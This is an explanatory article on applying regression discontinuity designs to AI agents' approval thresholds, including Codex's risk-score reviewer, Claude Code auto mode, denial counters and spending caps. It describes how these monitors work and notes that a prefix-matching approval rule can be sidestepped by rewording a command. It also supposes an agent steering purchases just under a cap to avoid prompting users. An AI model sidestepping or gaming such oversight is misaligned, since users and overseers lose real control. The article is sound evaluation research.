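# Regression discontinuity at confirmation, risk-score and spending-cap thresholds in AI agents

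## What is a regression discontinuity, and why use one on AI agents?

A regression discontinuity is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a rule that applies once some number reaches a fixed value. Doctors may, under a clinical guideline, start blood-pressure medication once a patient's systolic reading reaches 130. Patients at 129 and 130 are much alike in age, diet and underlying health, but only those at 130 get the drug under the guideline, so a sudden gap in how the two groups fare afterwards is good evidence of what the drug does. The method is well established. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik, 2023) cites a review that found more than 325 such studies in medicine alone.

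Some AI agents now work under rules of this kind. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions for a user, such as running commands or buying goods. When an action looks too dangerous or costs too much, the agent may stop and ask the user, or refuse. Designers would like to know whether these interruptions make users more or less careful. They could use the threshold at which interruptions begin to find out, but no published study appears to have done this with an agent's confirmation threshold.

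### A shopping agent with a $100 line

In an invented example, a shopping agent buys things on its own but must ask its user before spending more than $100. It orders running shoes for $64, and the user sees only the receipt. Before ordering a coat for $118, it shows the user the item and the total and waits for approval. This is a confirmation prompt, a request that the user approve one action before the agent performs it. The $100 limit is a spending cap, the amount above which an agent's purchase needs approval. A hard cap is stricter and blocks any purchase above the limit.

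Companies have begun to sell arrangements like these. ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature for OpenAI's personal agents, asks the user to review the items and total cost and approve each purchase before checkout, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. OpenAI plans to add spending limits but has not yet done so. Walmart announced in October 2026 that customers would be able either to approve every purchase or to let an agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. An analyst can compare purchases on either side of a limit, but has nothing to compare when every purchase requires approval.

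The deciding number can also be a risk score, which an automated reviewer gives to a proposed action to express how dangerous it is, rather than a price. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes a related procedure that scores an agent's whole run by combining the scores of its steps. The procedure uses completed runs to choose a threshold that keeps the estimated risk below a target. When a later run crosses the threshold, the agent abstains, retrieves its information again, calls a safer tool or passes the case to a human reviewer.

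To study this, an analyst needs telemetry, the logs that a product keeps of its users' and agents' actions. For the shopping agent, the log should record the price of each purchase, whether a prompt appeared, what the user answered and whether the user later returned the item. Walmart says customers will be able to track an agent's purchases separately from their own orders, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, and an analyst would need the same separation. Such detailed records may not be available. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* describes a shopper who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can pick the airline, accept a nonrefundable fare and add insurance, and often no record exists of which choices the shopper allowed and which the agent made alone.

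A confirmation prompt is meant to make the user look twice, but it could make users less careful if they trust the agent to flag anything serious and so stop reading receipts and give vaguer instructions. Taking less care because a safeguard makes one feel protected is known as risk compensation. The idea goes back to the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers' responses to compulsory safety devices had cancelled virtually all of the expected saving in lives, with fewer deaths inside cars but more among pedestrians.

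Later work on seat belts gives Peltzman's argument little support. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) uses American data from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants, and most of the estimates showed no rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. A few specifications did show a rise, and belt laws are only one part of what Peltzman studied, so the question is not fully settled for cars and is still unanswered for agents.

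### Why prompted purchases make a poor comparison

Comparing all prompted purchases with all unprompted ones can mislead an analyst about the prompt's effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the analyst measures regret as a return or a disputed charge within thirty days. If the agent never asked for confirmation, regret would be 2 percent for the cheapest purchases and rise by 4 percentage points for every $100 in price. Suppose also that the prompt cuts regret by 2 percentage points at every price.

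Suppose unprompted purchases cost $40 on average and users regret 3.6 percent of them. Prompted purchases cost $250 on average, and users regret 10 percent of them, but would have regretted 12 percent without the prompt. An analyst who compares the two groups finds that users regret prompted purchases nearly three times as often, and may well conclude that the prompt does harm. But the higher prices add 8.4 percentage points to the regret rate and the prompt removes 2, which leaves a misleading gap of 6.4 points.

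Risk scores create the same problem, and a better scoring model makes it worse. A good model gives dangerous actions high scores, so the actions that trigger a prompt were already more likely to end badly, whatever the user did. The Legal Context Protocol, which PYMNTS describes, halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. Those purchases differ from the rest in at least value and familiarity before anyone reviews them.

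Statisticians would usually compare prompted and unprompted purchases at the same price, say $150. That is impossible here, because the rule prompts every purchase above $100 and none below it. An analyst who "controls for price" in a regression is therefore guessing how the pattern below $100 would have continued above it without the prompt. The estimate depends heavily on that guess far from $100 but very little close to it, so a regression discontinuity compares purchases just below the threshold with purchases just above it.

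### From merit certificates to a formula

According to Cook's history of the method, *Waiting for Life to Arrive*, the psychologist Donald Campbell invented the design in 1958. Thistlethwaite and Campbell (1960) published its first use, a study of how a certificate of merit affects the students who receive it. In their survey of the design for economists, Lee and Lemieux say that paper introduced a way to estimate treatment effects without an experiment.

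The certificates depended on test scores, so the students who got one were already stronger, and a plain comparison of winners with losers would have mixed the effect of the certificate with the effect of ability. Students just above and just below the qualifying mark differ little in ability, but some have the certificate and others do not. If their later results jump at the mark, the certificate is the likely reason.

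A regression discontinuity study has three parts. The running variable is the score, amount or count that determines whether the rule applies, which for the shopping agent is the price. The cutoff, or threshold, is the value at which the rule starts to apply, here $100. The treatment is what the rule triggers, here the confirmation prompt. In a sharp design, the cutoff alone determines which purchases get the treatment, while in a fuzzy design, crossing the cutoff only changes the probability of treatment. The shopping agent's design would be fuzzy if the agent also asked for confirmation on some purchases under $100 because the seller was unfamiliar.

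Write *X* for the price, *c* for the cutoff and *Y* for the outcome. The estimand, meaning the quantity that the analyst is after before any question of how to calculate it from data, is in the sharp case

$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] \; - \; \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

The expression E[*Y* | *X* = *x*] is the average outcome among purchases that cost *x* dollars. The left-hand limit in the formula is the value that this average approaches as prices come down towards $100 from above, where the agent prompts. The term after the minus sign is the value it approaches as prices climb towards $100 from below, where it does not. With the invented numbers, regret approaches 4 percent from above and 6 percent from below, so τ is −2 percentage points. That is the true effect of the prompt, which the comparison of the two piles had turned into an apparent harm of 6.4 points.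 (A purchase at exactly $100 goes unprompted under this rule, whereas textbooks usually put the cutoff itself on the treated side. The limits are the same either way.)

### The continuity assumption

So far τ is only a gap between two averages. To call it an effect, the analyst has to assume something about purchases that nobody can observe. Give each purchase two potential outcomes: *Y*(1) is what happens if the agent prompts, and *Y*(0) is what happens if it does not. The $118 coat has a *Y*(0) too, but the agent did prompt, so the log holds only *Y*(1). The causal quantity of interest is the average difference between the two for purchases at the line:

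$$E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = c\,]$$

The continuity assumption connects the causal quantity to the formula for τ. It says that average regret would pass through $100 without a jump if the agent prompted for everything, and also if it prompted for nothing. In potential outcomes, E[*Y*(1) | *X* = *x*] and E[*Y*(0) | *X* = *x*] are both continuous at *x* = *c*. Every observed outcome above the cutoff is a *Y*(1), so the average outcome there approaches E[*Y*(1) | *X* = *c*] as *x* falls to *c*. Likewise, every observed outcome below the cutoff is a *Y*(0), so the average approaches E[*Y*(0) | *X* = *c*] as *x* rises to *c*. Subtracting the second limit from the first gives the causal quantity.

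This assumption allows regret to depend on price, even steeply, as long as it does not jump at $100 for some reason other than the prompt. The design is often explained by saying that purchases near the threshold are as good as randomly assigned to one side or the other, but Cattaneo and colleagues treat that as a separate framework with stronger assumptions. It requires the running variable, here price, to be unrelated to the potential outcomes within the chosen window. In the shopping agent example, if prices are spread evenly within each range, average regret is 5.6 percent for purchases between $80 and $100 and 4.4 percent for those between $100 and $120. The difference of −1.2 percentage points understates the true effect of −2 because regret also rises with price. Estimating the limit of average regret as price approaches $100 from each side removes that error.

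Continuity fails when something besides the prompt changes at the same price. If a shop offers free delivery on orders over $100, or a card issuer runs an extra fraud check at that price, the jump in regret mixes the effects, and the telemetry alone cannot separate them. Continuity can also fail because people choose which side of the threshold they are on. The blood-pressure example works only if patients cannot control their readings precisely, and Cattaneo and colleagues point to accidents that move a reading by a unit or so, such as an inaccurate device, a badly supported arm or a nervous patient. A purchase total is easier to control, because the user can see it before buying and remove an item. In the holiday example from PYMNTS, the agent itself can split the trip across several charges.

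No test can confirm continuity directly, because each curve is observed on only one side of $100. An analyst can still check whether things the prompt could not have affected, such as the age of the user's account, also jump at $100. If they do, the purchases on the two sides already differed before the agent asked for confirmation.

### A local effect

A regression discontinuity estimates the local effect of a treatment, which is its effect on cases at the cutoff. The effect elsewhere may differ. Two more familiar quantities are broader. The average treatment effect compares prompting for every purchase with prompting for none. The average effect on the treated covers all purchases that triggered a prompt, from $101 to the most expensive. Cattaneo and colleagues note that a regression discontinuity generally cannot estimate such broader effects, because the rule justifies a comparison only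 near the cutoff.

In the invented numbers, the prompt had the same effect at every price, which hid the problem. Real users might tap through a prompt for a $101 kettle and read every word of one for a $900 laptop, so even a precise estimate at $100 would not tell us the prompt's effect on the laptop purchase. The estimate would help a company that is thinking of moving the threshold to $105, but it would be a weak basis for abolishing prompts. The limitation is more serious with risk scores, because the actions at the cutoff are borderline by definition and the worst actions score far above it.

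### What crossing does, and who avoids crossing

The design suits AI agents because software applies the rule, so the cutoff is known exactly, and the same software can log the running variable. An experiment that randomly switched the safeguard off would answer the causal question more directly, but a company may not want to expose users to dangerous commands or to payments made without a confirmation prompt. Hospitals are a close precedent. They use automated scores, many now from AI models, to identify patients who may get worse, and alert staff when a score passes a threshold. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) calls the design a natural way to evaluate such alerts.

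An analyst can study two questions at the shopping agent's $100 line. The first is how crossing it affects users: whether a prompt makes them cancel bad purchases or leaves them more careless with the next one. To answer this, the analyst compares outcomes on the two sides, as above. The second is whether users avoid crossing the line, which the analyst investigates by counting purchases at each price. Bunching is an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a cutoff, such as many orders at $98 and $99. A density test checks whether the number of cases jumps at the line.

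Avoidance is a finding in its own right, but it can also bias the comparison of outcomes. Suppose that impatient users learn to keep their orders at $98 to avoid the prompt, and that they also regret more of what they buy. Purchases just below the cutoff then look worse than those just above it, even if the prompt has no effect. Statisticians call this manipulation, which means any influence on the running variable that sorts different kinds of cases to the two sides of the cutoff, with or without bad intent. An agent could cause the same problem if it learned to avoid interrupting users by picking a $98 coat over a $104 one, and did this more for some kinds of users than for others.

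## Which thresholds do real agents have?

Many rules that make an AI agent stop and ask do not use a number. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the proposed systems, users describe what an agent may do in ordinary language, choose from options such as "always", "once" and "never", label data as public or private, or write structured rules or code. A structured rule could contain a dollar amount, but most of these methods sort actions by kind, so there is no cutoff for an action to fall just below. The commercial agents mostly either asked the user very often or passed the decision to an automated reviewer that showed users little of how it worked.

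Some agents have numeric thresholds based on risk scores, counts of earlier refusals or dollar amounts. To judge whether a threshold can support a regression discontinuity, an analyst needs to know what the number measures, what happens at the cutoff, who can see the number and whether the logs include cases on both sides.

### The 80-point rule in OpenAI Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It asks for approval when it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as sending code to a remote server. In March 2026 OpenAI added an experimental option that sent these requests to a second AI model instead of the user. The code change, *Add guardian approval MVP* (minimum viable product), contains an exact cutoff. *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the Codex code, dates the change to 7 March 2026.

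The reviewing model read a shortened transcript of the session and the exact action that Codex proposed. It could also run read-only checks, such as listing a folder's contents. It then returned a risk level (low, medium or high), a whole-number risk score from 0 to 100, a short rationale and a list of evidence. The program used only the score to decide, approving the action if the score was below 80 and denying it at 80 or above. A comment in the code equates scores below 80 with low and medium risk, but the program did not check that the level and the score agreed, so it would have approved an action that the model labelled high-risk and scored 75.

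This rule has much of what a regression discontinuity needs, and the design is sharp. The reviewer's instructions explained what makes an action risky and gave the range of the score, but did not mention the cutoff of 80. After each approval or denial, the program sent a warning to the session with the verdict, score, risk level and rationale, so the user could see the running variable on both sides of the cutoff. The refusal sent to the coding agent contained no score.

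If a review took longer than 90 seconds, crashed or produced an unreadable answer, the program denied the action and recorded a score of 100. A harmless command whose review timed out therefore has the same score as the most dangerous command. An analyst who looks only at scores near 80 can ignore these cases, but they would distort a curve fitted to all scores from 80 to 100. The rationale normally shows that a review failed or timed out, so the analyst can remove these cases.

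The score is a whole number, so no action falls between 79 and 80, and a language model may produce round numbers such as 80 more often. It may also classify an action as unsafe first and then assign a score to match. The score reflects what the user asked for as well as how dangerous the action is. The instructions told the reviewer to treat a user's explicit request for the exact action as a strong reason to rate the risk lower, though not enough to excuse a clear data leak or damage to the system. The same command could therefore score 70 in one session and 85 in another, depending on what the user had typed.

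### Risk levels instead of a score

On 11 April 2026, *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026) still described the verdict of OpenAI's reviewer as including a risk score, but by May OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* referred only to risk levels. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead when the policy allows them, and the policy denies critical-risk actions. High-risk actions can go ahead only if the user has given enough authorization and no rule forbids them. OpenAI released another version of the reviewer shortly before 7 August, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so the May description may already be out of date.

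Risk levels cannot replace the score in a regression discontinuity because they do not identify the useful cases, such as high-risk actions that the reviewer nearly rated medium. Comparing medium-risk actions with critical ones has the same flaw as comparing prompted purchases with unprompted ones. Organisations can also replace part of the reviewer's policy with their own, so "high" may mean different things at different companies.

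Records are also limited. A follow-up change, *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI*, added risk information to the interface but left saving the review state for later. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists approval decisions among the events organisations can export from Codex. This export is off by default, and OpenAI's outline of the approval event includes the decision and whether the user or a setting made it, but no score. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's guide to the later reviewer, Codex keeps review transcripts on the user's own computer by default. A study of the 80-point rule would probably depend on whatever transcripts and warnings early users kept, and those users had all opted in to an experimental feature.

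### Claude Code's verdicts

Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a similar reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode. It does not appear to give users a score. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. In the first, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and outputs yes or no on whether to block the latest action. If the output is yes, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

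A language model computes a probability for each possible answer, so Anthropic could in principle record the first stage's probability of answering yes. That probability would be a running variable, but crossing its cutoff would only trigger a second review. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, the first stage flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent, or about one in twenty of those flagged. The design would therefore be fuzzy for blocking, and only Anthropic could carry it out.

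According to Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode, Claude Code shows users a list of recent denials and names the rule behind each one, such as "Data Exfiltration" (sending data out without permission). If the reviewer fails to reach a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action but leaves it off the list. An analyst with only this list would miss those blocks and have no approved actions to compare with the denied ones.

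In Anthropic's study of real sessions from May and June 2026, a model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and Anthropic counted ratings of 7 or more as serious. The model rated the sessions after they had ended, so reaching 7 had no effect on what the agent or the user did, and the rating cannot serve as a running variable.

### How few actions reach the line

Even with a perfect score, the analyst would have too few cases. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed. The automated reviewer checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7.

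Denials therefore made up about 1 percent of the reviewed actions and 0.07 percent of all actions. At that rate, an analyst would need about 1.4 million actions to get 1,000 denials, most of which would probably be too far from the cutoff to be of much use. If one denial in seven had a score from 80 to 84 (an invented figure), there would be one such case in every 10,000 actions, and the analyst would need 5 million actions to get 500 of them.

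The approved side could be just as sparse near the threshold. Most of the 713 approved actions may have been routine, and if they scored 10 or 20, an analyst could learn almost nothing from them about actions that score 79. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the proportions depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox settings. A wider sandbox would leave fewer actions to review, though perhaps riskier ones. An analyst would want to see the score distribution before starting a study, but the snapshot does not include it.

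### A prompt, a denial and a hard cap

Thresholds can also trigger different responses. In the shopping example, crossing the threshold brings up a confirmation prompt, and a person decides whether the purchase goes ahead. At the 80-point threshold, Codex received a denial, and the user had no decision to make. We therefore can't infer how a person responds to a prompt from an estimate of how a denial affects an agent.

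According to OpenAI's guide, when the Codex reviewer denies an action, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It may continue only by a materially safer route. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. In the snapshot, Codex found a safer route after four of the seven denials and asked the user after the other three. Claude Code handles denials in much the same way. A denial can lead to a prompt, but only after the agent has decided how to respond.

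Prompts and denials need different outcome measures. After a prompt, the analyst can measure whether the user cancels, asks for changes or later regrets having agreed. After a denial, the analyst can measure what the agent tries next and whether it finishes the task. Claude Code shows a short notice when it blocks a command, so the user may notice the denial, but they may also have left the agent to work alone for an hour.

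Under a hard cap, nobody can approve the action on the spot. Claude Code has an equivalent for data leaks, which its reviewer is designed never to approve, so users who want to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. After an ordinary denial in Codex, a user can select the recently denied action and approve one retry, which the reviewer checks again, taking the user's approval into account. If the 80-point rule had such an override, a study of it would be sharp for whether an action was denied but fuzzy for whether it eventually ran.

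Refusals also limit which outcomes the analyst can compare. If a shopping agent has a hard cap of $100, it never buys a $118 coat, so the user can't return it. The return rate above the cap is zero, however careful the user is. The analyst would have to choose an outcome that can occur on both sides of the cap, such as whether the user buys a similar coat elsewhere within a week. Similarly, a denied command can't delete any files because it never runs.

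### The change of defaults in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic moved many users from approval prompts to denials. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already set a different default. Enterprise users and developers using the API still had to switch it on, although Anthropic planned to change their default too. An update dated 22 October announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. One of Anthropic's reasons was that people approve nearly every prompt they see.

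OpenAI had not gone as far by May, when approval requests still went to the user by default, according to its documentation. However, Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions with automated review already accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes).

This change removes most of the prompts that serve as the treatment in research on user behavior. In the snapshot, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times under manual approval, but it stopped to ask three times with automated review. This 240-fold reduction is close to the roughly 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues report. The users who still see frequent prompts are increasingly those who chose to keep them, and they may be more cautious than other users. Even before August, many people did not see the prompts. Anthropic found that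 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Some confirmation prompts remain in auto mode. A user or an organisation can write a rule that always asks a person before certain commands, such as "git push", which sends code to a shared repository. The rule matches the beginning of the command, so Claude Code can send the same code with a slightly different command and trigger no prompt. Two nearly identical actions then get different treatment, but there is no score for how far each one is from the threshold. The analyst would also need to know why the agent worded the commands differently.

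### Counting denials

Both coding agents also have thresholds based on how often the reviewer has denied actions. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval and prompts a person for each further action that needs it. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the session instead. Codex stops its current turn (its work on one user request) and warns the user after 3 denials in a row or 10 within the last 50 reviews. Anything other than a denial resets Codex's count of consecutive denials.

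These counters are poor candidates, even though they have exact cutoffs and Claude Code's counter leads to prompts for a person. A count of consecutive denials can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, because the third denial ends the stretch of automated work. The formula for τ requires average outcomes as the count approaches the cutoff from both sides, but the only treated value is 3 and the nearest untreated value is 2, a whole denial away.

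The difference between two denials in a row and three may matter a great deal. Denials are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that has just failed to get one command approved may try something similar. If they were independent, the chance that three given reviews in a row would all end in denial would be about one in a million at the rate in OpenAI's snapshot. In a session that reaches three in a row, the agent probably kept trying to do something the reviewer would not allow, while in a session that stops at two, it probably gave up or found another way. Comparing these sessions mixes the effect of stopping the agent with differences in how agents respond to denials.

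With the longer counters, an analyst can at least see how outcomes change as the count approaches the threshold. A Claude Code session, for example, can have 17, 18 or 19 blocks before it reaches 20. The Codex count over 50 reviews can also fall, because old denials drop out of the window as new reviews come in, so a turn might move between 8 and 9 for some time without reaching 10. But neither counter has more than one value on the treated side, and few sessions reach the threshold. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, only about 10 percent of sessions contained any denials.

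An analyst would usually have to rebuild these counts from the sequence of reviews. Claude Code's list of recent denials is not enough for this, because it leaves out blocks without a verdict. If those blocks count towards the three, the rebuilt count will sometimes be two when the program's own count has already reached three.

### Dollar limits on purchases

Dollar limits are the real thresholds most like the invented shopping agent's. The best example so far is the set of limits Walmart announced, from which the customer chooses the one that applies. Prices can take thousands of values on either side of the limit. The customer knows both the price and the limit, and shops already have to record the price of every purchase. ChatGPT Wallet has no such limit yet. To use the Legal Context Protocol's rule, an analyst would need to find out the amount at which a purchase counts as high-value.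 Banks, card companies and employers may also limit what an agent can spend, and an analyst would have to ask the same questions about those limits.

Because customers choose different limits, the analyst should measure each price as a distance from the customer's own limit. For customer *i* with limit *cᵢ*, the running variable becomes *X* − *cᵢ*, and the cutoff is zero for everyone. A $110 purchase is then $10 above the cutoff for a customer with a $100 limit and $90 below it for one with a $200 limit. The analyst should compare purchases just below and just above the same limit rather than comparing these two directly, because a customer who picks a lower limit may be more cautious to begin with.

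Several details would decide whether the data are usable:

- **The amount that counts.** An item may cost $97 and its delivery $6. The purchase is below a $100 limit if only the item counts and above it if the total does.
- **The limit at the time.** A customer who wants a $150 jacket may raise the limit from $100 to $200 just before the agent buys it. The log has to record the limit that applied at that moment, and the analyst should check whether customers often change it shortly before a purchase.
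- **Abandoned purchases.** If the agent asks and the customer declines, the log should keep the attempt. Otherwise the purchases above the line are only those that customers approved.

Leaving declined purchases out of the log can badly bias a result. Suppose customers decline one in five purchases when the agent asks for confirmation, mostly ones they would have regretted. If the log keeps only completed purchases, the regret rate drops above the threshold, but the analyst cannot tell how much of the drop comes from declined purchases and how much from customers choosing better among those they completed. If the log also includes declined attempts, the analyst can count each as causing no regret and estimate the prompt's effect on all attempts.

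Round spending limits complicate the analysis because shops often price goods at $49.99 or $99.99, so purchases would pile up just below $50 and $100 even if no agent had a limit there. Goods at these prices may also differ from goods at $103 in ways that affect how often people return them. A limit of $87 would be much better for the analyst, but few customers would choose it.

The table ranks the thresholds from most to least suitable for a regression discontinuity. Thresholds rank higher if they have many possible values on both sides, if both sides are recorded, and if a person sees a prompt, since the main interest is in how users behave.

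| Rank and threshold | Running variable | What happens at the line | Who sees the value | Records on both sides | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Walmart's customer-set limits | Purchase price | The agent can no longer buy alone | The customer | Likely, if the shop keeps declined attempts | Best candidate, although customers and agents can influence the price |
| 2. Codex 80-point rule, March 2026 | Risk score from 0 to 100 | The agent receives a denial | The user, in a warning | Yes, where users kept the warnings or transcripts | Good in form, but absent from the May 2026 documentation and informative mainly about the agent |
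| 3. Hard spending cap | Purchase price | The agent cannot buy | Whoever sets the cap, and often the user | Only if the product logs refused attempts | Limited, because nobody can return or regret a purchase that never happened |
| 4. Claude Code, 20 blocks in a session | Number of blocks | A person approves further actions | The user can see most blocks | Analyst must rebuild the count | Poor, with one value on the treated side |
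| 5. Codex, 10 denials in 50 reviews | Number of recent denials | The turn stops | The user gets a warning at the line | Analyst must rebuild the count | Poor, for the same reason |
| 6. Either agent, 3 denials in a row | Number of consecutive denials | Manual approval or a stopped turn | As in the two rows above | Analyst must rebuild the count | Very poor, with only three values below the line |
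| 7. Codex risk levels, May 2026 | None, only ordered levels | The agent may receive a denial | The user may see the level | Decisions, if the organisation exports them | Unsuitable |
| 8. Claude Code verdicts | None available to users | The agent receives a denial | The user sees the matched rule | The denial list covers one side only | Unsuitable without internal data from Anthropic |
| 9. ChatGPT Wallet | None, because every purchase needs approval | No line | Not applicable | No unprompted purchases | Unsuitable until OpenAI adds spending limits |

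## How is the jump at a cutoff estimated?

In the shopping example, comparing average regret on the two sides of $100 understated the prompt's effect, because regret also rises with price. The standard estimator removes this error by fitting a straight line on each side and comparing the two lines at $100. Regret rises by 0.4 percentage points for every $10, so the line below $100 goes from 5.6 percent at $90 to 6 percent at $100, and the line above $100 goes from 4.4 percent at $110 to 4 percent at $100. The estimated effect is 4 minus 6, or −2 percentage points, which matches the true effect.

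### From a log to two lines

The analyst first chooses the unit, which is what each row of data represents. The natural unit is an attempted purchase for a shopping agent and an action that the reviewer scored for a coding agent. The user is a poor choice because one user may have dozens of actions on both sides of the cutoff. Each row also needs an outcome that occurs after the safeguard could have taken effect, such as whether the user returned the item.

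Next the analyst centres the running variable by subtracting the cutoff from it. With a cutoff of 80, a score of 83 becomes 3 and a score of 76 becomes −4. Each line's intercept is then its prediction at the cutoff.

The analyst then drops every row farther from the cutoff than some distance *h*, the bandwidth, and usually gives more weight to the rows closest to it. The default in rdrobust, a free software package for these designs, is the triangular kernel, a weight that falls evenly from 1 at the cutoff to 0 at the edge of the window. With a bandwidth of 10, an action that scores 82 has a weight of 0.8 and one that scores 89 has a weight of 0.1. Fitting both lines together means finding the four coefficients that minimise

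$$\sum_i K\!\left(\frac{X_i-c}{h}\right)\Big[\,Y_i-\alpha-\tau T_i-\beta(X_i-c)-\gamma\,T_i(X_i-c)\Big]^2$$

*K* is the weight, and *Tᵢ* is 1 for rows on the treated side of the cutoff and 0 for the others. The line below the cutoff has slope β and predicts α at the cutoff. The line above it has slope β + γ and predicts α + τ at the cutoff, so the fitted τ is the estimated jump. Cattaneo and colleagues advise against fitting a complicated curve to all the data on each side, because such curves tend to swing up and down near their ends, and both curves end at the cutoff.

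A programming tutorial on freeCodeCamp applies this procedure to invented data. An imaginary company sends a query to an expensive language model when a confidence score is below 0.85 and to a cheap one otherwise. The data set has 50,000 users with one query each, and the expensive model raises the share of completed tasks by 6 percentage points. With a bandwidth of 0.10 and equal weights, the estimated jump is 5.5 points, with a standard error of 1.3.

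### Choosing the bandwidth

A wider window includes more rows, so chance has less influence on the result. In the tutorial, the standard error falls from 1.8 points with a bandwidth of 0.05 to 1.1 points with a bandwidth of 0.20, while the estimates range only from 5.5 to 6.4 points. Widening the window has no apparent drawback here only because task completion in this data set does not depend on confidence, apart from the routing, so a straight line fits perfectly at any width. Even the crude comparison of all expensive queries with all cheap ones gives 6.3 points.

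Real relationships are curved, so straight lines fitted over a wide window can show a jump at the cutoff where there is none. Kolesár and Rothe (2016), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, demonstrate this with wage records for American men aged 16 to 64. They pretend that a treatment starts at age 40, where the true jump in wages is zero. Lines fitted within five years of 40 give a false jump of less than 1 percent, but lines fitted to all ages give a false drop of about 13 percent, because wages rise steeply for young men and then level off.

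If the curvature is roughly constant, the bias it causes grows with the square of the bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth quadruples the bias but reduces the standard error by only about 30 percent. The usual compromise is the bandwidth that minimises the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Software estimates the bias and variance from the data. Cattaneo and colleagues apply this method to a South African HIV programme, where patients qualified for immediate drug treatment if their CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, was below 350. The chosen bandwidth was 114, so they fitted the lines to data from patients with counts from about 236 to 464.

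### Intervals that allow for bias

The bandwidth that gives the best single estimate allows some bias in exchange for less variance. But the textbook 95 percent confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is calculated as if there were no bias. According to Cattaneo and colleagues, at this bandwidth it contains the true effect only about 80 percent of the time.

Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik proposed the standard remedy, the robust bias-corrected interval, in 2014. It makes two changes to the textbook version:

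$$\big(\hat\tau-\hat B\big)\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\hat V+\hat W}$$

The analyst estimates the bias from the curvature in the data, *B̂*, and subtracts it. Because that estimate is uncertain, the analyst also adds the variance it contributes, *Ŵ*, to the ordinary variance, *V̂*. The resulting interval is wider than the textbook one and may not be centred on the point estimate. In the HIV data, patients just above 350, who did not qualify, were 14 percentage points less likely to stay in care than those just below, with a robust interval from 5 to 22 points.

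Kolesár and Rothe instead have the analyst set a limit in advance on how sharply the true curve can bend, then widen the confidence interval to cover the largest bias that limit allows. Suppose the analyst believes that users' inspection rate strays no more than half a percentage point from a straight line over any stretch of ten risk-score points. With a bandwidth of 10 and evenly spread scores, the estimate could then be biased by at most about 0.4 percentage points. The analyst can learn from the data that a limit is too low, but never that it is high enough, so Kolesár and Rothe recommend reporting results for several limits.

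### Clustering by user

Ordinary standard errors assume that every row is independent, but actions by the same user are not, since someone who inspects everything on Monday will also do so on Tuesday. Clustered standard errors allow errors to be related in any way within a user and assume independence only between users. The freeCodeCamp tutorial didn't need clustering because each synthetic user had one query, but agent telemetry will almost always need it.

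The correction can be large. If every user contributes ten actions at the same score, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.2, the true variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what the ordinary formula gives, so the standard error is about 1.7 times as large. A user with actions on both sides of the cutoff increases the variance less, because the estimator subtracts one side from the other and part of that user's habit cancels out.

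In *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with Clustered Data*, Noack, Olma and Rothe (2026) found clustered standard errors in about 80 percent of the recent regression discontinuity articles they checked in American Economic Association journals, though little theory supported them. They prove that the usual version, which uses the residuals from the fitted lines, is valid when there are many clusters and none dominates the window. A single office account that runs an agent all day could break that condition. A second version, available in rdrobust, estimates the noise in each outcome from the rows with the closest scores. They find it flawed because some of those neighbours may belong to the same user and because it assumes that errors on opposite sides of the cutoff are unrelated. They propose a replacement that takes the neighbours only from other users.

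Clustering accounts for users who appear many times, but it does not help if an early prompt changes which later actions the agent proposes or what scores they get.

### When crossing only changes the chance of a prompt

In an invented example, a coding agent asks for confirmation when an action's risk score reaches 80. Some users have told it always to ask and others always to go ahead, so 5 percent of actions just below 80 trigger a prompt, and 85 percent just above it do. The outcome is the share of the agent's next ten unprompted actions that the user inspects. At a score of 80, the line fitted to the data below the cutoff predicts 12 percent, and the line fitted to the data above it predicts 15 percent.

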